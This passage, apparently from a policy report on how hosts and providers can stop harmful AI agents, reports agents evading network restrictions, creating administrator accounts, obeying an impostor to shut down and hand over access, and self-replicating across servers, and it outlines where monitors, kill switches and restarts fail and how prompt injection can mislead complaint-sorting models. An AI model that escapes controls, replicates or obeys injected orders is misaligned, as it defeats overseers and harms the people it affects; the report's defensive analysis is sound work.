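A model provider can refuse to answer the agent's next call, but the agent's program runs on the man's server. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes how the company's system reviews what agents are doing and can block further calls in a conversation if it finds a possible problem. The developer's program then receives an error, and the guide tells developers to stop sending the agent's actions, keep the records and not retry automatically. If the man's program ignores the error and keeps reloading the form, the flood continues.

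Coverage also depends on how a program connects to the model. OpenAI can stop some of the calls it monitors, but only sends alerts about others. It doesn't monitor calls made through its Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks apply to those. The system checks for agents that misinterpret their user's instructions in important matters, such as transferring sensitive data. The clinic's agent is doing roughly what the man asked, so the system might never flag it.

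An alert that OpenAI has paused a request means only that OpenAI has registered a block. According to the guide, this doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped, and developers should check their own records. A host should likewise watch the server's traffic after imposing a measure.

Sub-agents are easy to miss. Suppose the man's agent has started three others, one for each neighbouring county, on a different host's servers. Pausing the first agent leaves the other three running. The linked IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 would let a desk find all four from any one of them. Without such links, staff have to search for shared accounts, payment details or messages. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, so stopping one would have achieved little.

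A stopped agent can also start again. Many servers run a scheduler, which launches programs at set times, and some automatically restart any program that closes unexpectedly. If the host ends only the agent's program, the scheduler may launch a new copy at 09:00. Pausing the whole server also freezes the scheduler, but the flood may resume as soon as the host lifts the pause, so someone has to change the schedule or the agent's instructions first. Conversely, an agent blocked from starting again may still be running. ServiceNow, which sells business software, lets administrators set an agent's status to "off", which prevents new runs from starting, but staff would still need to check for one already in progress.

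Credentials can keep working after the agent that obtained them is stopped. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents acquired access tokens for its package server that were valid for a year, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. At 16:48 UTC on 19 July, an agent created an administrator account on the same server. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 but didn't delete the account until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours later. During that time, any agent still running that knew the account's login might have been able to use it.

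### Half-finished work and the limits of rollback

When the host blocks the man's agent, the agent may be holding six appointment slots. The flood ends, but patients still can't book those slots unless the clinic's website releases them after a few minutes. A clean-up script of the kind Shavit and colleagues suggested could release them, but the block would keep the script from reaching the clinic's website. The host could allow the script through, or the clinic could release the slots itself. The host should therefore ask the clinic what the agent has left unfinished.

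The checklist in *SoK* also includes freezing an agent's queues, the lists of tasks waiting to run. Freezing a queue keeps a half-finished order from going further and leaves the operator a record of what remained to be done. Before restarting the agent, the operator needs to find out which tasks had already gone through, or the agent may pay the same bill twice.

*Rollback* means cancelling or reversing what an agent has done. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company run largely by agents, which could reverse a mistaken change to someone's pay or to its internal data. They treat the question of when to reverse an action as separate from having the means to do so. If the agent has booked an appointment for the man, cancelling it might seem fair to the clinic, but he may need it.

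Rollback works best when one organisation controls the records and keeps earlier versions, and it works badly once the effects have spread. Nobody can unsend the agent's 38 emails or undo the morning a patient lost trying to book. A company can replace stolen passwords, but the thief still has any information he has already read.

Blocking harmful actions may not fix an agent that learns from experience. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between blocking a harmful event, repairing the faulty item that caused it, and repairing everything derived from that item. For example, the man's agent may have saved a note that holding and releasing slots reveals new openings. Blocking the agent's traffic leaves the note in its memory. The man could delete the note, but the agent may already have used it to write a booking script or passed it to a sub-agent. A high rate of blocked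 actions therefore doesn't show that the agents have recovered.

### Promised response times and tested switches

Official guidance tells organisations to prepare for stopping agents but seldom gives a time limit. In May 2026, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents. It tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, according to TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*. A control in the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security requirements, calls for a way to halt an agent "immediately". The description in myctrl.tools' *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control* doesn't define "immediately" in minutes or require a test.

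Other documents give testing more attention. *SoK* recommends that staff regularly rehearse their response to an imagined incident, partly so that they can contain a real one faster. On 18 September 2026, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, would require major developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026).

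OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This has much the same effect as a very low threshold for *p*, because uncertainty leads to a pause. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, according to The Next Web (2026).

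On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published those limits, an agent in a training run got around the network's restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member responded within another three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, Stan reports. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, OpenAI missed its limit by about two hours. Detection was fast, so better monitoring alone wouldn't have solved the problem. A drill that included the automatic stop might have found the fault beforehand.

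These limits cover alerts from OpenAI's own monitoring. If the clinic sent its report to OpenAI, the 30-minute rule wouldn't require anyone to open it.

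## False and hostile stop requests

The clinic's complaint is honest, but the host's staff can't know that when they open it. Someone who wants to halt a harmless agent can send an email with the same layout and urgent tone.

### Who gains, and how they might do it

Suppose a small bank runs an agent that holds suspicious transfers until an employee has checked them. A thief who has stolen a customer's password needs that agent stopped for perhaps 20 minutes. He can do this without breaking into any system if he persuades the bank's hosting provider to pause the agent.

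Other people might want a longer stop. A tyre dealer could try to get a rival's sales agent switched off in the first week of snow. An extortionist could threaten a shop with endless complaints unless it pays. A candidate's opponents could try to stop the campaign's agent the day before an election, when it is telling voters where to vote. All of them can choose the moment when a pause does the most damage, so a host that bases its threshold for pausing on the average harm from a mistaken pause will set it too low for these cases.

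| Route | What may expose it | What may still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented complaint | The host's records show no traffic to the complainant | Claims about harm the host can't see, such as abusive phone calls |
| Forged logs or screenshots | Times and volumes that don't match the host's records | Small changes to a genuine log |
| Another program that imitates the agent | An IP address or signature that belongs to someone else | A program that shares the agent's address |
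| Real traffic that the complainant provoked | The agent's history, which the operator holds | Any check that looks only at traffic |
| Impersonated official | A call to the agency's published number | A request from a hacked official mailbox, if nobody calls |
| Mass filing | Repeated wording, evidence or contact details | Reports spread over many accounts |
| Text aimed at sorting software | A person who reads the original report | A misleading summary that the person trusts |

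If a desk uses a language model to sort reports, a complaint can include a sentence telling the model to mark the case as urgent and already verified. The desk can limit the damage by having the model only pick out the IP address and times, which ordinary software then compares with the traffic records. Misleading the model achieves much less if it cannot pause anything, and this restriction does not disadvantage honest complainants.

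### False copyright notices

Stop requests are too new for much abuse to have been recorded, so the best evidence comes from copyright removal requests. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from 108 million of these, nearly all sent to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material clearly didn't match the work it had supposedly copied. Another 28.4% raised other doubts, such as whether the law allowed the copying.

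A separate sample of requests to Google's image search had a higher share of questionable requests, about 70%, but one person had sent 53% of the sample, and none of her requests was really about copyright. Without her requests, the questionable share was 36.8%.

These figures don't show how many senders were lying. An automated program that keeps reporting a dead website is a nuisance, but it isn't hostile. Google helped fund the research, although Urban and colleagues say it didn't influence the work. A critic at Nova Southeastern University, in *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, objects that a sample of notices sent mostly to Google can't support a claim about all notices, which is a fair objection to the percentages.

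Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online companies and notice senders. Nearly every company described deliberate abuse, in which people used copyright notices to harass competitors, silence critics or win personal disputes. Most companies removed material when they were unsure, and four said they removed everything anyone reported.

Google's lawsuit against two men in Vietnam shows how much damage false takedown requests can do. Google (2023) alleged that the men had used at least 65 accounts to report more than 117,000 web addresses, mainly belonging to rival T-shirt sellers. According to Google, they claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, among others, and on some forms entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name. Google removed a significant number of the pages anyway, because the forms contained the statements the law requires.

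Between August and December 2022, Google received false notices about more than 35,000 pages belonging to one of its advertising customers. Google estimated that the customer and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue before it could restore all the pages. The men Google sued over the notices never answered the lawsuit, so its claims never went to trial.

Google's case is extreme. The company has processed more than 9 billion removal requests, most of them legitimate, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*. But an abuse desk that learns to approve any request with the right fields filled in will also approve the rare hostile one.

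### False officials and AI-written complaints

Technology companies sometimes give police a customer's details without a court order if someone's life is in danger. In March 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police. Some of the forged requests came from hacked police email systems, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed them. A hacker could also use a police email account to ask a host to stop an agent, and claim that the emergency left no time for checks.

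AI makes complaints easier to write. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) describes a small number of accounts, working mainly in Vietnamese, that used its models to draft complaints about independent Vietnamese news outlets on Facebook and YouTube. The drafts were short and generic because the users supplied only the posts' titles and text. They alleged that a video broke the rules but gave no evidence. OpenAI banned the accounts but couldn't tell whether anyone had filed the complaints. All the posts it identified were still online in October 2024.

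The case is therefore evidence of an attempt that seems to have failed. Those complaints were also vague enough for a platform to dismiss fairly easily. A false stop request might come with several pages of plausible log lines, which a model can write as easily as a vague complaint. Staff would have to check those lines against the host's own records, and a flood of such requests could keep them from getting to the clinic's report.

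Karaganis likewise said in TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* that automation had produced so many copyright notices that people could no longer review them properly. He said this was so even though automated senders made fewer mistakes on average than human ones.

### Agents that obey an impostor

A hostile complainant may not need to fool the host if the agent takes orders from them directly. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that ran on OpenClaw, the program behind MJ Rathbun. The agents had email accounts and could talk to people on Discord, a chat service.

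One researcher changed their Discord name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash compared the account's permanent ID number with the owner's and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity.

According to the case summary, Ash then followed the impostor's orders to shut down, delete files and hand over administrative access. A caption, however, describes Ash only as beginning to prepare the shutdown.

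Other researchers influenced Ash without posing as its owner. One persuaded it to keep a link to a shared rulebook, then added a list of banned people to the rulebook. Ash removed several people from the chat server, including members of the research team. The rulebook also announced a "security test day", which led Ash to email another agent to try to make it shut down.

Pressure also got Ash to agree to a stop request. Ash had disclosed private information about a researcher, who demanded one remedy after another and finally told it to leave the server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again each time someone addressed it. It couldn't remove itself from the server, and when its owner told it to stay, it did.

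These cases show what can happen but not how often. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Shapira and colleagues also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent, so their agents were easier to fool than a more careful operator's would have been.

Still, the results are a reason not to let an agent shut itself down whenever someone with the right name asks. The agent should verify an owner's stop command using something an impostor can't copy, such as a cryptographic key or a permanent account ID, and apply the same check in every channel. The stop switch should be outside the model, for example in the owner's hosting account.

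Permission to pause an agent should also be separate from permission to delete files or change administrators. That way, if an impostor manages to pause the agent, the real owner can restart it with its memory and settings intact.

The clinic's receptionist asked the man's agent to stop, but it offered to discuss Thursday instead. An agent could safely honour such a request without checking who sent it, as long as it only stopped contacting the clinic and told its operator, because a liar would gain only an end to the messages.

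### Defences and what they cost real victims

A host can apply the same principle by blocking only the agent's traffic to the complainant's own website. A false complaint then gains the sender very little. The thief couldn't use such a block to disable the bank's monitoring agent. A shop could use it to keep out a rival's price-checking agent, but the shop was free to block that agent anyway.

The host has to know that the complainant controls the website, or a rival could get a delivery company's agent blocked from the site of the company's biggest customer. *Verifying the sender* can be quick. The host could send a link to an address at clinic.example and wait for someone to click it. A code placed on the clinic's website would be stronger proof, but the clinic's web company doesn't open until 10:00. People whom an agent defames or phones may have no website to verify, and blocking the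 agent from a website wouldn't help them.

Requiring an account is a much weaker check. Google's online form required an account, and the two men allegedly created 65 of them. Requiring an identity document would deter more liars, but it would also deter people who are afraid of the operator.

Staff could have exposed many of the forged police requests by calling the agency named in them. They should look up the agency's number themselves, because a forger will put his own number in the email. The call usually takes a few minutes, though a small police force may not answer at night. If the claimed harm is serious and the host's records support the claim, staff can impose a narrow block while they keep trying to reach the agency.

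*Rate limits* slow down mass filing. If each account could report only ten web addresses a day, 65 accounts would need 180 days to report 117,000. But an attacker can open more accounts, and one successful false report is enough to stop the bank's agent. The limit should cap how many reports each account files, not how many are filed against an agent, because forty clinics may have good reason to report the same agent on the same morning.

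A desk should also count only confirmed reports. One company in Urban and colleagues' interviews suspended a user's right to post after a second copyright notice, even if nobody had shown that either notice was valid. Under a similar rule for agents, someone could stop a competitor's agent with two false emails. Companies should be equally careful about acting on each other's decisions. In one case, Google cancelled a website's advertising account because of notices sent to its search service.

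Checking *sender track records* would have caught some bad copyright notices. Several companies told Urban and colleagues that the best predictor of a poor notice was a first-time or occasional sender. But the clinic also fits that description. Most people harmed by an agent will probably never have reported one before, and a patient fraudster can build a good record by filing accurate reports first.

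The desk could therefore prioritize reports from senders with a good record, without demoting reports from senders who have no record. It should check reports more closely if the sender has lied before. In the earlier experiment, an unknown individual's notices worked as well as StopBadware's, which supports this approach because good evidence can make up for a missing reputation.

*Short, reversible pauses* limit what a liar can gain, but a mistaken pause can still do harm. Google eventually restored its customer's pages, but the customer had already lost the holiday sales. A 20-minute pause would be enough for the thief. If an agent protects people, its host should agree on an emergency contact with the operator in advance and call that contact before pausing anything.

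An attacker could also keep an agent paused for a long time by sending the same complaint every day. If a pause ends and the complaint hasn't been confirmed, the host should ask for new evidence before pausing the agent again. This makes a second pause harder to get for a real victim whose first report was too weak, so the host should tell them exactly what was missing.

*Notifying the operator* is often the only way to expose a lie that doesn't show in the traffic records. The operator may have a contract for a load test, or a history showing that the complainant lured the agent into repeated visits. But an absent operator can't object in time, and others may be afraid to object to an accusation. Only one of the companies and notice senders in Urban and colleagues' study received more than a handful of counter-notices a year.

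Dishonest operators can object too. One copyright owner reported seven counter-notices in two years, five of them from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew the owner wouldn't sue there. A host shouldn't lift a block merely because the operator has filled in a form, especially if the host's own records still show the flood.

If a complaint procedure shares names and contact details, one party can use it to harm the other. A company told Urban and colleagues about allegedly abusive former husbands who had filed copyright complaints against their ex-wives' pictures. To object, a woman would have had to send a counter-notice that revealed her current address. A desk that handles stop requests should therefore withhold both sides' contact details when it forwards complaints and objections.

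### Why section 512(f) rarely deters liars

Under section 512(f) of US copyright law, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" in a takedown notice that content infringes copyright must pay the resulting damages, including legal fees. People who send false counter-notices face the same liability.

The word "knowingly" protects many careless senders. In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), a federal appeals court decided that a sender needs an honest belief that the material is unlawful but doesn't have to investigate fully. The ruling in *Lenz v. Universal Music* later required copyright owners to consider whether the law permits the use, but an honest mistake is still a defence, so a victim has to prove what the sender was thinking to win.

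The damages each side can recover are also unequal. A victim of a false notice can recover only losses it can prove, which may be less than the cost of a lawsuit. A copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 for each work without proving any loss. One company described rejecting a doubtful notice as "betting the company".

Google could easily afford the case and had unusually strong evidence, including a YouTube video, apparently linked to one of the men, that explained how to beat competitors with fake complaints. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), a federal court in California gave Google a default judgment on 27 September 2024, about 21 months after the attack on its advertising customer ended. The court ordered the men to stop, but the order may be hard to enforce in Vietnam. Google asked for no money at that stage, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against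 DMCA Scammers*.

Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) concludes that section 512(f) has "no real teeth". This is partly a guess, because nobody can count the false notices that the rule has deterred. But Urban and colleagues found only a handful of court cases testing it by 2016, and every company they asked about it said it gave no meaningful protection. Courts have sometimes applied it, as in 2004 against Diebold, a voting-machine maker that had used copyright notices to suppress embarrassing documents.

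Urban and colleagues would extend the penalty to reckless claims and let victims recover a limited fixed sum. They would also require senders to swear that they believe the infringement claim is accurate. Senders now swear only that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner.

A rule that penalises reckless claims in stop requests could deter honest victims from making them. The clinic can't be sure that the program is an AI agent, and it shouldn't risk a fine for guessing wrong. The rule should cover only claims about things the clinic can reasonably know, such as its own identity, whether it has changed its logs and whether it authorised the traffic.

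### Article 23 of the DSA

The DSA avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a lawsuit. If someone frequently sends obviously unfounded notices, Article 23 requires an online platform to warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable time. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices they sent, what share of their notices were unfounded, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what they intended.

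Under Article 23 of the DSA, the platform doesn't have to prove a financial loss or find the sender in Vietnam. But the rule applies only to frequent abuse, so a thief who sends one well-timed false request would escape it. A sender can also come back under another name. Like the DSA's complaint system, the rule covers online platforms and exempts most small ones, so the man's host probably wouldn't have to follow it.

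A host could adopt a similar rule voluntarily, but it should not ignore a suspended sender completely. A shop that once lied about a rival's agent may later have its website flooded by a real one. The host could still check that shop's reports by hand and act only on those that match its own traffic records.

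## Agents on open-weight models with no reachable operator

Suppose the man has downloaded an *open-weight model*, whose parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can copy and run, and his agent uses it on hardware he controls. No model provider has a record of the agent's calls or an account to close, so the clinic can't get the agent stopped through one. Some people instead pay a company to run an open-weight model for them, and that company can cut them off like any other model provider.

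The model's developer can't stop the agent, because existing copies of the model will keep working even if the developer stops offering the download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains that a developer can't fix weaknesses in a model it no longer hosts. Users can also cheaply remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and disable any separate monitoring.

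The clinic can't assume such an agent is weak, either. In July 2026 AISI reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before V4-Pro. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months.

That leaves the operator, who may be anonymous, as MJ Rathbun's was, or at work with his phone off. He may have forgotten about the agent, or never have known about it because someone else put it on his machine. If the clinic can't reach him, it has to turn to the companies whose services the agent still depends on.

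### Cutting off services one by one

| Service | Who can cut it off | Evidence they would need | Side effects | What can continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented server | Host | IP address, exact times and matching traffic in the host's own records | Anything else on the server stops | Copies on other machines |
| Domain | Registrar or registry | Proof of phishing, malware or other DNS abuse | His website and email stop | The flood |
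| Email account | Email company | A full email with its headers | He may miss personal messages and warnings about the agent | Requests to the booking form |
| Code-hosting account | The platform | The account name and links to the harmful posts or code | His other projects stop, and evidence may disappear | Programs the agent has already downloaded |
| Paid service, such as internet phone calls | The company selling it | Times of the calls and the numbers involved | His own calls stop | Anything that doesn't need the service |
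| Payment | Bank or card company | A charge linked to the agent, probably with evidence of fraud or another crime | His other purchases fail | Whatever he has already paid for |

The clinic should start with the host, because the host's server is sending the flood. The other companies matter more when the agent uses their services to do harm, as with abusive emails or phone calls.

Suspending the man's email account could even prolong the flood, because the host may send its warning there and he may need the account to reset his server password. The email company could instead block outgoing messages but still let him receive them. A code-hosting platform could freeze an account but keep its pages, which investigators may need.

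Cutting off payment is slow. If the man paid for October's server rental on the 1st, cancelling his card on the 12th would leave the server running until November. His bank also can't see what the server is doing, so it would have to rely on information from the host or the police. If he paid in cryptocurrency, there may be no bank or card company to ask.

### Rented servers, home computers and hijacked machines

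If the agent runs on a rented server, the clinic's email to the host works unchanged, because the host doesn't need to know which model the agent uses. Someone also has to keep paying for the server. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for a machine that can run a capable small model at $1 to $2 an hour. Thirty days would cost $720 to $1,440, so if the operator disappears, the agent should stop soon after his card stops working, unless it finds another source of money.

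An agent on a home computer needs no hosting company, and its owner pays no server rent. Two of the models that Air and colleagues tested are small enough for a consumer graphics card, so the man could leave his agent running on a gaming PC and pay only for electricity. The IP address would identify his broadband company, which can match it to a household. Disconnecting the household would stop the flood, but it might also cut off the internet his daughter needs for homework or disable his father's medical alarm.

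When an agent runs on a hijacked machine, its IP address leads to the machine's owner, who is also a victim. If someone hacked an architect's office server and put the agent on it, the host or broadband company would contact the architect. She would probably want to help but might not know how to remove the agent, and shutting down the server could stop her business. The hacker may also control many other machines. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices.

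The clinic can look up whether the address belongs to a hosting company or a broadband company, but it can't tell whether someone has hijacked the machine. Its report should therefore describe the traffic without accusing the company's customer.

### Whether an agent can survive without an operator

An agent needs no special ability to keep running after its operator has forgotten it, but it would have to obtain new machines, and perhaps money, to survive attempts to stop it. METR described this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024 and, according to Air and colleagues, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

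AISI's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, is an attempt to measure the abilities such an agent would need. Its 20 evaluations cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. AISI tested seven models in a closed environment, simulating outside services where possible. In 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at a task. The number fell to nine on the hardest versions.

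Every model failed a simple identity check that required a fake ID card and a matching selfie. The models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running. AISI reasons that a model probably can't replicate on its own unless it can do all of these tasks, and that even a model that can do each one separately might fail to do them in sequence.

The December 2025 update showed that success rates on 11 of the evaluations had risen from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models were still weakest at the later steps, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* notes that AISI also had no evidence that models tried to replicate spontaneously.

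In May 2026, Air and colleagues instructed open-weight models to break into a test server and set up a working copy of themselves there. Excluding attempts in which the model refused, the small Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 9 of 47. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rates to about 27% and 7%.

In one run, the small model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened after the first instruction.

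Conditions in the test were much easier than on the real internet. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. The servers also had powerful graphics chips, which few machines on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding suitable machines, which they didn't test.

A simple calculation shows why that obstacle matters. Suppose each copy runs for *T* hours before someone removes it, tries to copy itself to *a* suitable machines an hour, and succeeds with probability *p*. On average it leaves behind

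*R* = *aTp*

new copies. If *R* is below 1, the agent tends to die out, and if *R* is above 1, it tends to spread. When Air and colleagues had copies of the larger model attack a third machine, about 6% of the attempts without a refusal succeeded. If every copy found one suitable machine an hour, *R* would reach 1 after about 17 hours. The Dutch host in the earlier study took a median of 27.5 hours just to notify a customer about comparable abuse, which would be too slow. If a copy found only one suitable machine a week, hosts would have almost four months to remove it.

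Nobody knows the real value of *a*, and it will probably rise as capable models shrink. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of replication on cheap household devices, which Tom's Hardware described in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The researchers ran a medium-sized model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 1,400 an hour. An agent that slow would struggle to hold a conversation, but it could still start a script that runs quickly.

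In another test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 directed the copying of a small model across eight simulated devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, too many for the devices to hold, so it ran on a separate server. No other open-weight model that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Whoever controlled the separate server could have stopped the spread by switching it off.

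According to Cybernews, Anthropic's researchers estimate that a model small enough for cheap devices could manage the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at the same rate. That is an extrapolation, and the test was easier than a real network would be because it used a simulated network with deliberately open devices. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems", which is fair in one respect, since ordinary computer worms have long spread without anyone directing them.

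80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses METR's 2026 study of agents inside AI companies, argues that training rewards models for solving problems aggressively by whatever means they can find. An agent might therefore take extra computing power to finish a task, without any wish to survive. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) said that AI systems had already broken into and out of computer systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical. For now, an agent without a reachable operator is more likely to be one that a person left running, or launched to cause harm, than one that escaped.

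### Checking who rents computing power

Banks must verify their customers' identities under *know-your-customer* rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power. The scheme would apply above a threshold chosen to capture development of the most capable models. The man's small server would fall far below it.

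In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposed rule defines cloud services broadly enough to include basic processing and storage on which customers run their own software. If the man lived in Britain and rented his server from an American host, the host would have to verify his identity, but it would not have to do so for an American customer running the same agent.

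The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security notes that the proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rule for AI cloud services would also cover foreign resellers and allow special measures to restrict malicious users' access. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* summarises a copy from March 2025, when the rule was still a proposal.

The host can block the flood without knowing who the man is, so a verified name would mainly help the clinic afterwards, when it wants compensation or the man opens an account elsewhere. A verified name is more useful against someone who deliberately runs harmful agents under several names. It wouldn't identify the person who hijacked the architect's server, because the host's records would name the architect.

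Collecting identity documents creates a new risk for honest customers. Victims of a data breach can't change their faces the way they can change a password. Observer's *KYC’s Insider Problem and the Case for Confidential A.I* (2026) describes how the Tea app exposed passports by leaving a database open to the public. Weak checks also don't stop determined criminals. The same article describes a Lithuanian case in which criminals had about 75,000 active SIM cards registered under false or recycled identities.

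Hosts could reduce the privacy risk by deleting the identity document after confirming that a real person is responsible. Chan and colleagues suggest that an identity check might reveal only that such a person exists. But deleting the document would make a later investigation harder.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warns of significant compliance work for cloud companies and their resellers. Checking only customers who rent powerful graphics chips would be cheaper and cover many people running their own models, but it would miss a script that floods a clinic from the cheapest server available.

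Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that broad identity rules for AI would hinder speech and innovation. If regulators couldn't distinguish dangerous cyber work from routine work, companies might avoid the field, leaving fewer people to improve security. Cato would first try higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practices. Higher penalties do little against someone the police can't identify, but Cato is right that supporters of identity checks should show that the checks add something to these measures.

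### Duties on hosts, identity checks by services, and blocklists

A duty on hosts to review reports would help the clinic more directly. The one-hour review proposed earlier would work for open-weight agents too. The host should also look for copies on the customer's other servers. Air and colleagues point out that copying an AI model produces large file transfers and unusual use of graphics chips, but ordinary AI companies produce the same signs. Cutting off every customer who shows these signs would do a lot of damage, so a host needs a victim's report or other evidence of harm before it acts.

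Careless enforcement could also harm researchers. Air and colleagues rented machines from several companies for their experiment, and an automatic shutdown might have ended it. Researchers could give the host an emergency contact and proof that they control the test machines. A duty to act on harm to outsiders should rarely affect such work, and it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing or downloading a model.

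Services could instead check the agents that use them. The Straits Times opinion article *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026) predicts that every individual and business will need such checks. ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* explains that existing checks don't suit agents because they compare a document with a face, and an agent has neither. The service needs to know whose authority the agent is using and whether that authority is still valid.

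Chan and colleagues use the term *identity binding* for verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent, and compare it to car registration. The clinic could require a confirmed phone number before holding an appointment. That would stop one person from repeatedly holding dozens of slots, but the agent could still overload the page, and patients without a phone would need another way to book. An agent on the architect's server might use her accounts and pass the check in her name.

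The models' failure on AISI's identity test suggests that such checks can slow down an agent acting alone. But the evidence is already dated, as AISI expected scores to improve substantially because image generators had advanced since the test. A human accomplice could also supply the agent with real documents.

A *shared blocklist* works even if nobody identifies the operator. If the first few clinics reported the agent's address to a common list, the other clinics could block it before the agent reached them. This could also block innocent people, since addresses change hands and several people can share one. Entries should expire after a day or so unless new evidence arrives, and the list needs a quick way to correct mistakes. Like an abuse desk, the list's managers should count only confirmed reports.

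### Who should respond when the agent runs on local hardware

Chan and colleagues observe that no intermediary can monitor agents that people run locally, and they leave open which organisations should respond when such an agent causes harm.

If the agent runs on a home computer, the broadband company is the best place to report it. The company can match the internet address and time to a customer, and it can check for heavy traffic to the clinic without reading its contents. It could forward the complaint without revealing the man's name, and block traffic from his home to the clinic's website if he didn't answer. Some broadband companies already restrict service to customers with infected devices, and in the earlier trial this worked much better than email. The company would need a mailbox for outsiders' reports and someone to read them at night.

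Customers may reasonably object to their broadband company policing what they run at home. The company should therefore act only on specific reports of harm, and never search for agents or inspect which models people have downloaded. It should also keep the household's other connections working, partly because someone may depend on them for emergency calls. It will miss agents that nobody reports, but this is acceptable because the alternative is monitoring every home.

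When an agent runs on hijacked machines, each broadband company or host can deal with its own customer, but somebody has to connect the cases. A national incident-response team could do this and tell owners how to clean their machines, while the police look for the person behind the hijacking. If the machines are in several countries, the national teams would have to share evidence. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the US president on a cyberattack by rogue agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

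The clinic needs help before that work is finished. If the agent connects through a proxy, the clinic can ask the proxy company to block traffic to its website, even if nobody yet knows whose computer is using the proxy. If the company doesn't answer, the clinic has only its own block and any shared lists it can use.

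## Botnet takedowns and hosts that ignore complaints

If an agent runs on hundreds of hijacked machines, the clinic could write to dozens of broadband companies and still be flooded by the machines it missed. Police and technology companies have long had this problem with botnets. In the simplest kind, each hijacked machine, or *bot*, regularly contacts a *command server* for the criminals' instructions. Whoever takes over that server, or the domain name that leads to it, can cut the criminals off from all the bots at once. The bots then contact a *sinkhole*, a server run by police or researchers that records the bots' addresses and sends back nothing harmful.

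### How police took over Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as malware for robbing bank accounts. Its operators later let other criminals pay to install their own malware on the infected computers.

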